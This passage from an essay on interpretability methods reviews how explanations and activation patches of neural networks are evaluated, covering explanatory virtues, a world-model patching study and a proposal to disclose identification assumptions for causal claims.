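*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) approaches the problem from the philosophy of science. It begins with two published explanations of how a model performs the same algorithmic task. Both seemed sound, but they contradicted each other, and researchers had no agreed criteria for choosing between them.

Their framework first requires an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real parts of it, give a step-by-step causal account and make testable predictions. Among explanations that meet these conditions, it prefers those with more "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data used to develop it, and fruitfulness is the probability that it gives to new data. Another virtue, co-explanation,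 is how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than separately:

$$\text{co-explanation} = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \cdots P(x_n \mid E)}$$

Suppose that under an explanation $E$, each of two patches has a 50% chance of changing the answer, and that both patches do change it. If the patches are independent under $E$, the probability of this result is 25%, and the co-explanation is 0. If they share a cause under $E$ and always succeed or fail together, the probability is 50%, and the co-explanation is log 2, or about 0.69.

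Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuits are strong on testability and on fitting the model's behaviour, but weak on co-explanation and general laws, because researchers usually study each circuit separately. None of the eight criteria for patches and circuits addresses this weakness. If a set of heads explains three tasks, its scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality on one task don't reflect that it also explains the other two.

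The toy network shows why fruitfulness matters. The patch on B1 could work by activating the network's normal route to class A or by activating unit 3. Both explanations account for the flip when $c$ is 0. When $c$ is 1, the first predicts class A and the second predicts class C, so the output in that case distinguishes between them.

The framework is hard to use as a scoring system, despite its formulas. Most of them require probabilities for experimental results, but a circuit only produces outputs, so a researcher would first have to add assumptions about noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave open how to measure simplicity, which they consider one of the most important virtues. They favour compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a tighter bound or a shorter proof, but nobody yet knows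 how to get useful bounds this way for much larger models.

### The nearest thing to scoring patches on all five

No published study seems to apply the whole list to patches. The closest is *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026). Liu and Chen trained a recurrent network, which updates an internal state of 192 numbers at each step, to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They then patched this state once to represent a change in one disc's velocity and let the network predict the next 12 steps without further help.

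A patch had to produce the intended trajectory, preserve whatever the change shouldn't affect, keep the motion physically valid, and outperform controls such as random patches and patches aimed at the wrong target. The first requirement corresponds to validity. Physical validity resembles plausibility, but it applies to the predicted motion, which could be realistic even if the hidden state is unnatural. Liu and Chen also looked for the smallest number of learned directions that would work, a form of sparsity. Of the numbers they tried, four was the smallest that met their criteria. None of the four requirements corresponds to proximity or diversity.

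None of the five criteria includes a comparison with control patches. Velocity patches passed this comparison, but patches meant to change a disc's position failed it. The simulator also provided the exact trajectory that each change should produce, whereas researchers have no exact expected result for most questions about language models.

### Stating assumptions instead of adding scores

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers rely too much on scores of any kind. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the evidence. Lin and Liu name three for activation patching:

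- Circuit completeness: the components under study account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency: the outcome measure reflects the property that the researcher cares about.

They want researchers who make a causal claim to state in the abstract that it is causal, and to name the strategy that supports it. Researchers should also list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. This follows the practice in econometrics, where researchers still argue about causes but expect one another to state their assumptions.

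Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so in part. One person coded the papers, which weren't a random sample. The audit also lists no test that could have falsified the claims Wang and colleagues made about the "John and Mary" circuit. But Wang and colleagues' completeness test comes close to testing the first assumption, and the circuit failed it.

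A second audit covered 30 papers, and again none had a dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section could hardly appear. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions; their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. The audits support the view that formal disclosure is rare, but they don't support a precise estimate of how often its absence leads to unsupported claims.

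A completeness score tests the first of these assumptions, and running a patch through the circuit alone tests the second. Using several outcome measures gives some evidence on the third. In the toy network, the circuit scored perfectly on natural inputs, so the researcher had no reason to look at unit 3. She would have known to look there if she had written down the assumption of pathway exclusivity.

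No score can replace the statement, because the score stays the same when the claim changes. A researcher might claim only that the patch on B1 makes the network answer A when $c$ is 0, or might also claim that the network normally reaches A through the same units. Only the second claim requires pathway exclusivity, but the patch gets the same score either way.

Disclosure can also become a formality, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. A researcher can write, without having checked, that her patch activates no dormant circuits. In the toy network, she can check by looking at one unit. In a language model, the best available tests miss many pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range, so an honest researcher would often have to say that the assumption is only partly tested.
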